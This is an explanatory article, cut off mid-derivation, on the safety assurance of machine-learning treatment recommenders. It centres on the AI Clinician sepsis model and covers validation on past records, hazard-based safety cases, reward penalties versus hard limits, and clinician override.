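# Safety assurance of machine-learning treatment recommenders in medicine: validation, error bounds and clinician override

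## What treatment recommenders do and why their errors are hard to see

A treatment recommender is software that learns from patient data and suggests a drug, a dose or a change of therapy for a particular patient. Researchers have built recommenders for insulin dosing, choosing between diabetes drugs, blood-pressure support in intensive care and, more recently, the whole plan a primary-care clinician writes at the end of a visit. Many only advise clinicians, who make the final decision.

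Bad advice from a treatment recommender can injure or kill, so a hospital needs good reason to believe the software is safe before using it on a ward, and someone has to keep checking it afterwards. Engineers call this work safety assurance. For treatment recommenders, it relies on testing before use, a stated limit on how often the software errs, and a clinician who can reject its advice. The running example is the AI Clinician, a research system for sepsis that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

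### What a later test can settle

A diagnostic tool assesses a patient's current condition, and a biopsy, a culture or a few weeks of waiting will usually show whether it was right. Prediction tools can also be checked, after a longer delay. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, describes an early example in which Celi and colleagues used data from 3,014 intensive-care patients' first 24 hours to predict how much fluid the patients would need on the second day, with 77.8% accuracy. They could calculate that accuracy because the patients' charts showed what happened on the second day.

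A treatment recommender predicts that a patient will do better on treatment A than on treatment B. If Y(A) and Y(B) are the patient's outcomes under each treatment, the benefit of the advice is Y(A) − Y(B). The patient receives only one of the two treatments, so the outcome under the other, called the counterfactual outcome, is never observed, and no scan or blood test can recover it. If a patient gets the recommended dose and dies, the chart looks much the same whether the dose or the disease was to blame. Similarly, a patient who recovers slowly on the wrong drug is still counted as having recovered.

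Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) evaluated both diagnoses and management plans in a Boston clinic study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. Google's conversational system AMIE interviewed 100 patients before urgent-care appointments, listed possible diagnoses and drafted a management plan for each patient. Eight weeks later, the researchers checked the lists against the patients' charts. AMIE's list contained the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three did in 75%. The final diagnoses were not quite independent of AMIE, because the treating clinicians had its list before the visit. There was no answer key for the plans, so three evaluators, blind to authorship, rated them against the primary-care clinicians' plans. The ratings showed no significant difference in appropriateness or safety but favoured the clinicians on practicality and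 cost. These ratings are expert opinion about how AMIE's plans would have turned out, because the study withheld the plans from patients and clinicians and nobody carried them out.

Researchers can estimate the missing outcome by comparing patients who got A with other patients who got B, since hospital records include many of both. But this comparison can be distorted by confounding, which occurs when the reasons for choosing a treatment also affect the outcome. For example, if doctors give a drug mostly to the sickest patients, those who take it may do worse than those who don't, even if the drug helps.

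| | Given the drug | Not given the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 40 of 80 die (50%) | 12 of 20 die (60%) |
| Mild cases | 2 of 20 die (10%) | 12 of 80 die (15%) |
| All patients | 42 of 100 die (42%) | 24 of 100 die (24%) |

The drug lowers mortality in both groups, yet in the pooled record it appears to nearly double mortality. A model that includes severity as a variable can correct for this. But doctors also act on information that nobody records, and Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, identifies the core problem in acute care as records that only partly capture why the sickest patients get different treatment. Random assignment removes confounding because treatment no longer depends on the patient's condition. But it yields an average difference between groups, and even a flawless trial generally leaves the harm rate (the share of patients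 who do worse under the recommended treatment than they would have under the comparison) only partly known.

### Four kinds of recommender

Dosing models suggest how much of an already chosen drug to give. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, tested one such model in a trial of 149 inpatients with type 2 diabetes. Each day the software used the patient's glucose values and insulin regimen to calculate doses for the next 24 hours, which a physician confirmed or changed on the morning round. Over five days, patients whose doses were calculated by the software spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, against 73.6% for patients whose doses senior endocrinologists set. That met the trial's standard for being no worse, which allowed a shortfall of up to six percentage points. Insulin is probably among the easier cases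 for assurance because too large a dose shows up quickly as low blood sugar, although the effect of a different dose on the same day remains unknown.

Treatment-effect models are used to choose between treatments. Dennis, Young and colleagues (2025), in *A five-drug class model using routinely available clinical features to optimise prescribing*, predict a patient's HbA1c, a blood measure of longer-term glucose control, 12 months after starting each of five classes of diabetes drug. Their model is a regression on nine routine features, such as age, body mass index and kidney function. Each feature interacts with the drug class, so a high body mass index can favour one drug over another. The software lists the drug class with the lowest predicted HbA1c first. The gap between two predictions is the expected difference for people with those features, as *Dirichlet process mixture models to impute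 missing predictor data* explains for an earlier two-drug model, and the difference for an individual patient may be much larger or smaller.

In English primary-care records, patients who happened to start on the model's first choice had an HbA1c about 5 mmol/mol lower after a year than matched patients who started on another drug. This comparison is open to confounding, so Dennis and colleagues also checked the predictions against three randomised trials. The predictions were consistent with the trial results after recalibration, but the researchers had no comparable trial data for GLP-1 receptor agonists, one of the five drug classes.

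Some treatment involves a series of decisions, each of which changes the patient's condition before the next. For these cases, researchers use reinforcement learning, which means learning a policy by maximising a numerical reward, usually from past records. A policy is a rule that maps the available facts about a patient to a treatment. Doctors also have policies in this sense, though most are unwritten. The AI Clinician is a treatment recommender based on reinforcement learning.

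Language models suggest management plans in prose. AI Consult, which runs inside the electronic record at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, reviews what the clinician has documented and raises alerts. An early evaluation, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), reported 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, then reported a randomised trial that assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Expert reviewers were again more likely to find the assisted treatment plans appropriate (odds ratio 1.71). Patients did not clearly do better. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of the assisted group and 2.0% of the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the tool, but the 95% interval of 0.55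 to 1.08 is also consistent with no effect. Failures were rare, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Still, better treatment plans on paper are weak evidence of better outcomes for patients.

### How the AI Clinician works

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to an infection. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the international treatment guidelines (Belley-Cote, De Waele and colleagues, 2026), estimates that there are about 49 million cases a year. Antibiotics treat a bacterial infection, but the patient's blood pressure can meanwhile fall dangerously. Doctors maintain it mainly with intravenous fluids, which refill the circulation, and vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that tighten blood vessels the disease has relaxed.

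Clinicians traditionally give fluid until it stops helping, usually at least 30 mL per kilogram of body weight, and then start vasopressors if the patient is still in shock (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020, *Artificial intelligence in health care*). The 2026 guidelines keep fluids first, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. How to balance fluids and vasopressors in a given patient remains in dispute, and the AI Clinician was meant to help settle that question.

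Komorowski and colleagues used data from 17,083 intensive-care admissions for sepsis at a Boston teaching hospital. They took up to 72 hours of each stay, around the estimated onset of sepsis, and divided it into four-hour steps. Each step had 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and the treatment so far. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar readings, called states. The model does not distinguish between patients in the same state.

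An action is a pair of doses for the next four hours: the total volume of fluid and the highest rate of vasopressor. Each has five levels, one for none and four bands that run, for fluid, from under 50 mL to over 530 mL. Five times five gives 25 possible actions. The researchers counted how often each action in each state led to each next state, and turned the counts into probabilities, T(s′ | s, a). The reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and −100 if not, with nothing in between. The value of taking action a in state s is then

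Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ V(s′)]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, R is the reward on arrival, and V(s′) is the value of carrying on from there. The discount factor γ is 0.99, so a reward fourteen steps away still counts for about 87% of its size. The algorithm starts from a random policy, works out these values, switches every state to its highest-valued action, and repeats until nothing changes. What comes out is in effect a lookup table with one pair of doses for each of 750 states.

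In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) defend waiting 90 days for the reward even though blood pressure responds within the hour. They argue that treatments which improve short-term readings can worsen long-term survival. They concede that four-hour steps are coarse. They also limited the policy to actions doctors take fairly often, by dropping any transition that occurred fewer than five times in the data. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the doctors' decisions matched the recommended action. In the other 237, nearly a third, doctors took the recommended action 5% of the time or less, so there is less evidence for it.

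The model also uses only the patient's current state and ignores the path that led there, so it could recommend abrupt changes in vasopressor dose that go against usual practice, as Habli and colleagues point out. The policy scored better than the doctors' own on past records, but Jeter and colleagues soon disputed that estimate, and the policy's developers have said it is nowhere near ready to be a medical device.

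A policy that departs from current practice is also subject to distribution shift, a difference between the patients or practice in the test data and those in actual use. The cause often lies outside the recommender. In all three of the diabetes trials above, for instance, patients responded to the drugs more strongly than the model predicted, probably because people in trials take their medicine more reliably. But a recommender can also cause shift itself. In the second set of hospitals where Komorowski and colleagues tested their policy, patients were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and following the AI Clinician's advice would have raised this to 30%. A ward that followed the advice would soon have many patients whose treatment history is uncommon in the data. Zhao therefore uses the distance between a new policy and existing practice to measure how much of the intervention remains untested.

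### The three safeguards and how they depend on each other

Testing is meant to remove most faults before the software reaches a patient. Developers then state a limit on the errors that remain, for example that at most 2% of recommendations will be unsafe, meaning that they break a safety rule written in advance. Clinicians are meant to use this limit to judge how far to rely on the tool, and to catch the remaining errors by override, which means rejecting or changing a recommendation. If 20 recommendations in 1,000 are unsafe and clinicians stop 16 of them, the catch rate is 80% and four reach patients.

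The safeguards can fail for the same reason, although the arithmetic treats them as independent. Patients lose fluid through sweat and breath, which the electronic record does not capture. In an example from Habli and colleagues, software that relies on the recorded fluid balance may therefore suggest more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged. Testing on past records will probably miss this fault because they lack the same measurement. The stated error limit comes from those tests, so it is either too low or correct on average but badly wrong for this patient.

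The last safeguard is now a clinician who has good reason to think the software is rarely wrong. This makes automation bias likely, which is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A clinician who examines the patient and overrides the advice prevents the harm and, if the reason reaches the developers, gives them a fault to test for. If the clinician accepts the advice, all three safeguards have failed, and the chart may show only that a sepsis patient got worse.

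A count of overrides also doesn't show whether clinician review, the last safeguard, is working. In the insulin trial, physicians adopted 752 of 760 recommendations. Nearly all the doses may have been right, which would fit the glucose results, but physicians who had stopped checking would have produced the same count. Habli and colleagues argue that clinicians get little from the software if they work out their own answer every time, but are accepting its advice blind if they don't. They conclude that nobody can assure the software in isolation, because the system now includes the clinician.

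The scheme also assumes that clinicians are strong where the software is weak. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) examined this assumption with a different sepsis recommender in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. On the records of 6,928 patients, the recommender's advice scored better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but the advantage disappeared in complex cases, such as patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems. They also gave six complex cases to 228 critical-care physicians. Without advice, the physicians chose a treatment that an expert panel rated optimal only 47.1% of the time. A suboptimal choice is not necessarily unsafe, and physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than they would have by always following it. But the complex cases, where the software most needed correcting,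 were also hard for the physicians who would have to correct it.

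## Setting the intended use, the hazards and the safety requirements

Somebody has to write safety rules that define unsafe recommendations before anyone can count them. Sepsis researchers have mostly used AMLAS, a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. Developers work through the stages as they build the model, and return to an earlier stage when a later one exposes a fault. Each stage ends in a written argument. Together these arguments make up the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

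AMLAS starts from safety requirements for the whole system, meaning staff, equipment and software together, and assumes that these are right. They come from a hazard analysis that the team has to do first. AMLAS has a feedback step for missed hazards that later stages may reveal, but it would be unwise to rely on that step.

### Stating the intended use

Before looking for hazards, the team writes down which patients the software is for, where it will run, who will use it and how much it decides by itself. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, argue that a safety claim only makes sense relative to a context like this. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of software that predicts deaths among Covid-19 patients in intensive care. Its predictions depend heavily on which patients a hospital admits to intensive care, which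 changes with the number of free beds.

A weak statement of intended use for the AI Clinician would be "decision support to optimise the treatment of sepsis", because it covers both a child in an emergency department and a patient with bleeding around the brain whose doctors are deliberately keeping the blood pressure high.

A usable statement of intended use needs more detail, because every later test depends on it. It might specify adults in intensive care who meet the Sepsis-3 criteria (suspected infection plus a set degree of organ failure), are within a 72-hour window around onset, and have no limits on active treatment and no condition that calls for an unusual blood pressure. It might also specify that the user is an intensive-care doctor, and that the software suggests a fluid volume and a vasopressor dose for the next four hours, each of which the doctor must approve before the patient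 receives it.

| Later test | What the weak statement leaves open |
|---|---|
| Past patient records | Which patients belong in the test, so developers can drop a group the model handles badly |
| Stated error limit | Whether to divide the errors by all decisions or only by those where the patient was at risk |
| Study of overrides | Whether to recruit consultants, junior doctors or nurses, and when they see the advice |
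| Clinical trial | Whom to enrol, and which usual treatment to compare with |
| Monitoring after launch | Which uses are outside the approved scope |

NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* tells manufacturers to document the software's limitations so that nobody extends its use in unsafe ways.

Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, were unusually precise about autonomy. They built a safety case for another sepsis model, which recommends the same two treatments as the AI Clinician but uses a neural network instead of a lookup table. In their workflow, a doctor records a dose, sees the model's dose, and then makes the final decision. This takes longer than showing the advice first, but it lets researchers measure how much the advice changes the doctor's decision. Jia and colleagues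 would drop the first step once trust in the model was established, which would change the intended use. Doctors who have already committed to a dose may be harder to sway, so evidence from the old workflow might not hold for the new one.

### Listing the hazards

A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm if nobody controls it. Jia and colleagues looked for hazards with a team of two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and one intensive-care consultant. They used SHARD, a technique adapted from a method in the chemical industry. The team drew the workflow as a series of steps and asked how each step could depart from what was intended, using five guidewords: omission, commission (doing something unintended), early, late and incorrect.

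For vasopressors this gave six hazards: the patient might get no vasopressor, an unnecessary one, the wrong one, the wrong dose, one too late, or a sudden change of dose from one step to the next. The team left out giving a vasopressor too early because doctors are still studying whether earlier vasopressors help. This is reasonable, but it means the hazard list has a gap wherever a clinical question is unsettled, and many questions about sepsis are.

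Jia and colleagues then focused on sudden changes in dose. Norepinephrine has a half-life of seconds to minutes, so a sharp cut can drop a patient's blood pressure quickly and a sharp rise can cause dangerously high pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm. Each dose might look sensible by itself, so someone reviewing recommendations one at a time would probably miss the problem.

Working backwards through the workflow, the team found 19 possible causes. Some, such as a kinked line or a nurse's arithmetic error, have nothing to do with software. Others involve the wrong patient's data, or a doctor who accepts a sharp change because of automation bias. Only five come from the model's design and training. Preston, Sujan and Habli complain in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* that safety assurance often looks only at technical criteria and so overlooks hazards that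 arise from how people and the technology interact.

A list like this needs more clinical input than one consultant can give. The team had no nurse, although in the workflow nurses administer the vasopressor and usually adjust it at the bedside. NHS Digital wants clinicians involved before AMLAS begins and again when the team sets requirements, checks the data and tests the software in practice, but they need not be the same clinicians each time.

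### From a hazard to a rule, and from the rule to the model

A hazard such as "sudden change of dose" is too vague to test. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to translate it first into a requirement on what the component must do, whatever technology it uses, and then into measurable requirements on the model's output. These must cover both performance, meaning how well the model does on safety-related outputs, and robustness, meaning how well it handles inputs that differ from its training data, for instance after a sensor fails. Experts then review the requirements, or the team simulates a system that meets them, to check that they would control the hazard.

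Jia and colleagues' main requirement was that sudden changes in the recommended dose be "close to clinician practice". They counted a change as sudden if it exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive steps, and examined the largest change for each of 2,160 test patients. The model recommended sudden changes for 756 patients (35%), while clinicians made sudden changes for 60 patients (3%).

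The team traced the fault to two parts of the design. The model had no direct information about how far a new dose departed from the last one, so they added this as an input. They also added a term to the cost function, the quantity that training tries to make small:

λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The term is zero for any change up to 0.75 and grows steadily beyond that, and λ sets its weight. After retraining, the model recommended a sudden change in 170 patients (8%), a fall of 77.5%. The hazard analysis had exposed a serious fault and led to a specific repair.

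The evidence that the model now meets its requirement is weaker. The model's rate of 8% is nearly three times the clinicians' rate, but Jia and colleagues accepted it as close. If they had set a limit of 4% of patients beforehand, the model would have failed. AMLAS calls for acceptance criteria of this kind and suggests current practice as one source for them.

The 0.75 threshold also misses some large dose changes. The model chooses among five vasopressor levels, whose median doses are 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. Going from zero to the top level is a change of 0.786, which breaks the rule. Going from 0.04 to the top level is a change of 0.746, which doesn't, although the effect on the patient would be nearly the same. The new cost term also begins at 0.75, so it doesn't discourage that jump either. Jia and colleagues group all changes up to 0.75 in a single category, so some of the improvement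 could come from the model jumping to the top level from 0.04 instead of from zero.

Requirements must also cover the training data. Hawkins and colleagues ask whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and cite a model for predicting kidney failure whose training patients were 93.6% male. Relevance is an obvious worry for the AI Clinician. Its training records date from 2001 to 2012, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, and a hospital would have to argue that they still resemble its own practice.

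Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted it to reinforcement learning in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. They point out that a single action is hard to label safe or unsafe when the danger may lie in the sequence of actions, as with sudden dose changes. Their version replaces the fixed datasets with plans for training, testing and verification, and they demonstrate it on a simulated delivery vehicle that learns to avoid an obstacle. Developers can explore the vehicle's safety limits by letting it crash repeatedly in simulation, but no sepsis simulator is good enough for exploring the safety limits of treatment.

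### Assembling the safety case

The safety case connects all of this so that an outsider can follow a claim down to its evidence. York's researchers draw it as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. Boxed claims split into smaller claims, with the assumptions and context noted beside them, until each branch ends in a piece of evidence. A diamond marks an unfinished branch. A full application of AMLAS produces 34 items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for a car's pedestrian emergency brake.

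Jia and colleagues' tree starts with the claim that the risk of delivering fluids and vasopressors in sepsis is controlled. They chose "controlled" because nobody can eliminate that risk. The claim has one branch for fluids and one for vasopressors, and the vasopressor branch is divided by hazard. One hazard is a sudden change of dose, which six barriers are meant to control: the clinician and their training, the infusion pump, the model's design, its evaluation, the choice of patients for the data, and interpretability (helping the doctor understand the advice).

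A reviewer should look first at the diamonds, which mark the unfinished parts of the argument. In this tree they mark the whole fluids branch and every vasopressor hazard except the sudden change of dose. Jia and colleagues say openly that their evidence concerns one hazard, and the supplement to their paper analyses others. But a hospital manager who saw only the top box could easily think the argument was finished.

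The quality of the evidence also varies. The table of dose changes directly supports the claim about evaluation. The interpretability claim rests on a ranking, across the whole dataset, of patient features by how well they predict whether the model recommends any vasopressor. This ranking is a useful sanity check for developers, but it would not help a doctor decide whether a particular dose is wrong for a particular patient. Treating clinicians as a barrier to unsafe advice requires separate evidence of how often they stop it.

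### Four rules for the AI Clinician

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician. The team included Komorowski, who led the original work. They looked for choices that nearly any doctor would call dangerous, whatever their view of the dispute over fluids and vasopressors. They asked what too much or too little of each treatment would look like, and had expert clinicians refine the answers over several rounds.

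Two of the four resulting rules use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how full the circulation is. Pressures are in millimetres of mercury, and "blood pressure" means the average over a heartbeat.

| Hazard | Patient's condition | Unsafe choice | Decision points with this condition | Clinicians' unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure left untreated | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
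| Too much vasopressor | Blood pressure above 95 | Top dose, over 0.65 micrograms/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Low blood volume left untreated | Blood pressure 55 or less, venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Fluid overload | Blood pressure 75 or more, venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Top dose, over 240 mL an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

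For each hazard, Festor and colleagues compared the clinicians' share of unsafe choices with the AI Clinician's over the same N decision points, using the statistic

z = (p_AI − p_clinicians) / √(2p(1 − p)/N)

where p is the average of the two shares. A value beyond about ±1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. The AI Clinician made significantly fewer unsafe choices for three of the hazards. For untreated low blood volume the difference was not significant, but with only 661 decision points the gap would have had to exceed about five percentage points to register. For excess vasopressor, a gap of about an eighth of a point would do. The formula also treats the decisions as independent. Many come from the same patients, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the p-values suggest.

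The team then changed the reward, which had depended only on survival, to also subtract 30 points whenever a clinician in the training records had made one of the four unsafe choices. They found by trial and error that a deduction of this size was needed to change the policy, and retrained the model on the same kind of records.

| | Unsafe choices among 984,269 decision points | Share | Compared with clinicians |
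|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% | |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% | about 6% fewer |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% | 12% fewer |

The retrained policy recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly because it now treated low blood pressure that the original had left untreated.

### How much the lower counts are worth

By this rule, clinicians left low blood pressure untreated in 54% of the cases where it occurred. To investigate whether these were lapses in care or reasonable decisions, Festor and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which decisions would break each rule. The untreated patients tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, so doctors may have judged them well enough to tolerate a low reading. The team had tried to exclude patients near the end of life, whom doctors might rightly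 leave untreated, but acknowledged that some remained in the data.

The policy is judged against clinicians' decisions, so if many of the 15,630 untreated cases were sound judgements, a policy that treats more of them is not safer and could give vasopressors to people who don't need them. The pattern for excess vasopressor is more worrying, because those patients were sicker and Festor and colleagues suspect that staff sometimes left a high dose running by mistake.

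The thresholds are also open to dispute. Habli and colleagues noted in 2020 that a single blood-pressure target for sepsis increasingly looks inappropriate, and trials reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* do not settle whether early fluids should be generous or restrictive. Festor and colleagues partly answer this objection by repeating the comparison over a range of blood-pressure cut-offs, with similar results. However, this does not address the two rules that depend on venous pressure, which they call a poor proxy for fluid status. They also did not test whether patients did worse after an unsafe choice, because it is difficult to estimate outcomes under a policy nobody followed.

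The four rules also leave out hazards that Festor and colleagues say still need to be added, including giving extra fluid to patients with heart failure or fluid on the lungs. The rules don't cover sudden changes in vasopressor dose either, although Jia worked on both projects and had already found this hazard in the other sepsis model. The AI Clinician could therefore satisfy all four rules while swinging between no vasopressor and the maximum dose. The project's web page, University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician*, mentions five scenarios, but the paper has four. There may be an ordinary explanation, but a safety case should include a hazard log that records why an item is no longer included.

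The clinicians' four counts add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. Some decisions may have broken two rules at once, or one figure may be a misprint. The discrepancy matters because it is nearly as large as the effect of retraining, which removed only 1,150 unsafe choices.

The choice of denominator matters more than any of this. The unsafe rate of 1.9% is low because most decision points could not have broken any of the rules. Only about 158,000 involved a patient in one of the four conditions, and among those the retrained model's unsafe rate is about 12%. Both rates are correct, but which one a hospital should be told depends on whether the intended use is every septic patient in intensive care or mainly the unstable ones, and the weak statement above leaves this unclear.

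### Penalties and hard limits

The retrained model still made 18,929 choices that its developers had defined as unsafe. A reward penalty lowers an action's score but doesn't forbid the action. Suppose the model assigns 80 points to leaving a patient untreated and 45 to the best safe alternative. A 30-point penalty lowers the first score to 50, so the model still recommends no treatment.

The AI Clinician groups patients into states, which may weaken the penalty further because the rules apply to each patient's own readings but the penalty is averaged across the group. If 10 of the 100 records behind "no treatment" in some state involve dangerously low blood pressure, the average penalty for that action is only 3 points. The model may still recommend no treatment for the whole group, which is unsafe for those 10 patients. A bigger penalty would help them, but could lead the model to recommend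 treatment that the other 90 don't need.

Festor and colleagues argue that making the policy safer reduced its performance only slightly. Its estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, and they expected some fall because the new reward subtracts points for unsafe choices. But if survival still earns +100 and death −100, a value of 99.5 implies that almost every patient would live. That is hard to believe, so the estimate is poor evidence that there is no trade-off between safety and performance.

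The alternative is a hard limit, which reinforcement-learning researchers call a shield. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, describes a version that checks each action after the policy has chosen it and replaces any action outside the permitted set for that patient with one inside it. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, a correctly built shield guarantees that a policy will respect a constraint, at least for the rules the shield contains and the readings it receives. Gross notes that shielding remains largely unexplored for sepsis.

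It is odd that the AI Clinician team did not use a hard-coded rule against obviously dangerous decisions. In *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a University of York blog post, Festor and Komorowski explain that Jia had identified the lack of such a rule as a hazard. They describe a penalty as the remedy, which still leaves the model without the rule.

However, a hard limit can block correct treatment if its threshold is wrong for some patients. Doctors deliberately raise blood pressure in some patients with bleeding around the brain, and a block on high-dose vasopressors above a blood pressure of 95 would stop that treatment every time. A mistaken penalty would shift the policy only slightly, so with a block it matters more that the intended-use statement excludes the right patients. A block also reduces the count of unsafe recommendations to zero by construction, so the count no longer measures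 the safety of the underlying model. Developers should therefore record how often the block was triggered.

Some hazards are harder to block than others. The software can prevent an excessive dose by capping it. But to correct a failure to treat low blood pressure, it has to choose a drug and a dose, which is the decision whose safety is in question. In that case, it would probably be better for the software to withhold its advice and alert the doctor.

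Developers can combine the approaches. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) describes a sepsis model with explicit limits on the patient's condition, such as oxygen saturation of at least 92%, and a separate guard against treatments rarely given to similar patients in the training data. The guard applies even when the model predicts a good result, on the grounds that the model's predictions are least reliable for rare treatments. This gives some protection against hazards that nobody listed, provided they involve unusual treatment, but it would not catch a mistake that is common in the training data.

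Checking a model against dosing rules also doesn't show why it recommends a treatment. Gross trained a policy on a benchmark built from about 17,000 sepsis records, and it achieved the best survival probability possible in that benchmark. Inspection showed that the policy relied mostly on the doses the patient had already received and much less on how the patient's condition was changing. Such a policy could pass a set of dosing rules on past records and still go wrong on a ward where doctors dose differently.

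## Testing a recommender on past patient records

Safety rules catch choices that nearly any doctor would call dangerous, but they don't show whether patients would do better under a policy that obeys them. Researchers usually estimate this from past patient records because doing so puts nobody at risk, and for most recommenders it is the only test anyone has run. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies that learned policies from past records. Only three had tested their policy prospectively on patients, two had used a simulator, and the other 45 relied on past records alone.

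### Two comparisons that mislead

The simplest score is how often the policy agrees with doctors, but this only measures imitation. A policy that improved on some of the doctors' decisions would score lower than one that copied them all. Low agreement is still worth knowing about, because it indicates how much of what the policy recommends has not been tried by doctors.

Another test, which can mislead, compares patients who happened to receive the recommended treatment with patients who didn't. Komorowski and colleagues did this for the AI Clinician. In their second set of hospitals, patients received very nearly the recommended vasopressor dose 58% of the time and the recommended fluid dose 36% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were closest to the recommended ones, and it rose as doses went further above or below them.

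Severity of illness can confound this comparison. Suppose doctors give no drug to 100 mild patients, of whom 5 die, and a high dose to 100 severe patients, of whom 40 die. A policy of never treating anyone matches only the mild patients' care. Mortality is then 5% among patients treated as the policy recommends and 40% among the rest, so a useless policy appears to save lives because the patients whose care matched it were less ill.

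Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, showed that plotting mortality against the gap between given and recommended doses can make even random recommendations look good. They took the records of 19,275 sepsis patients from the Boston database used to train the AI Clinician and drew this graph for a policy they had trained, for random doses and for no treatment. All three graphs were U-shaped, with mortality lowest where the gap was near zero, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. Most doses in the data are small, so the lower dose levels are all close to zero and the gap depends mostly on the given dose. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the gap even when the recommendations are random. Three of the AI Clinician paper's five authors, including Komorowski,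 also co-wrote this paper, which came out six months before the AI Clinician paper presented the same kind of graph as validation.

### What the records must contain

Better methods assume that the records include every important factor that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and that doctors sometimes took the recommended action with similar patients. Statisticians call the second assumption overlap or positivity.

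No statistical test can confirm that the records include every important reason for a treatment choice, so clinicians who know the disease have to judge whether they do. Grouping patients into states, as the AI Clinician does, can also discard information that the records contain. Gottesman and colleagues tested the effect of grouping by sorting patients into 100 groups, training a policy, and repeating the process from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. The data and the learning algorithm were the same each time, which means that much of the advice depended on how patients happened to be grouped.

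Researchers can check overlap by counting how often doctors took each action in each state. Overlap matters because a learning algorithm may favour actions that nobody has tried. Gottesman and colleagues found that their trained policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all of these patients aggressively, and many had died. The training data therefore contained many bad outcomes for aggressive treatment and almost none for minimal treatment.

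The AI Clinician's developers guarded against this by leaving out actions that doctors rarely took. But overlap has to hold for a whole course of treatment as well as for each decision. If doctors take the recommended action 5% of the time at each of ten steps, the full sequence appears in about one in ten trillion records.

### Importance weighting

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new treatment policy would perform, using data gathered while clinicians followed their own. One method, importance weighting, counts some patients more heavily than others so that the records resemble those the new policy would have produced. For example, if clinicians gave a drug to 20% of patients in a particular clinical state and the new policy would give it to all of them, each treated patient gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each untreated patient gets a weight of zero.

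For a series of decisions, the probability of a patient's whole record h under a policy π is

P(h) = P(s₁) × ∏ π(aₜ | sₜ) × T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where s₁ is the patient's starting state, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy chooses action aₜ, and T is the probability of the next state. The goal is the average return R(h) under the new policy, but the available records come from the doctors' policy. Multiplying and dividing by the probability of each record under the doctors' policy gives

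V(new) = Σ P_new(h) R(h) = Σ P_doctors(h) × [P_new(h) / P_doctors(h)] × R(h)

The term in square brackets is the weight. The starting state and the transitions appear on both the top and the bottom of the fraction and cancel, because a patient's body responds to a dose in the same way whoever chose it. This leaves only the policies:

w = ∏ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ | sₜ)

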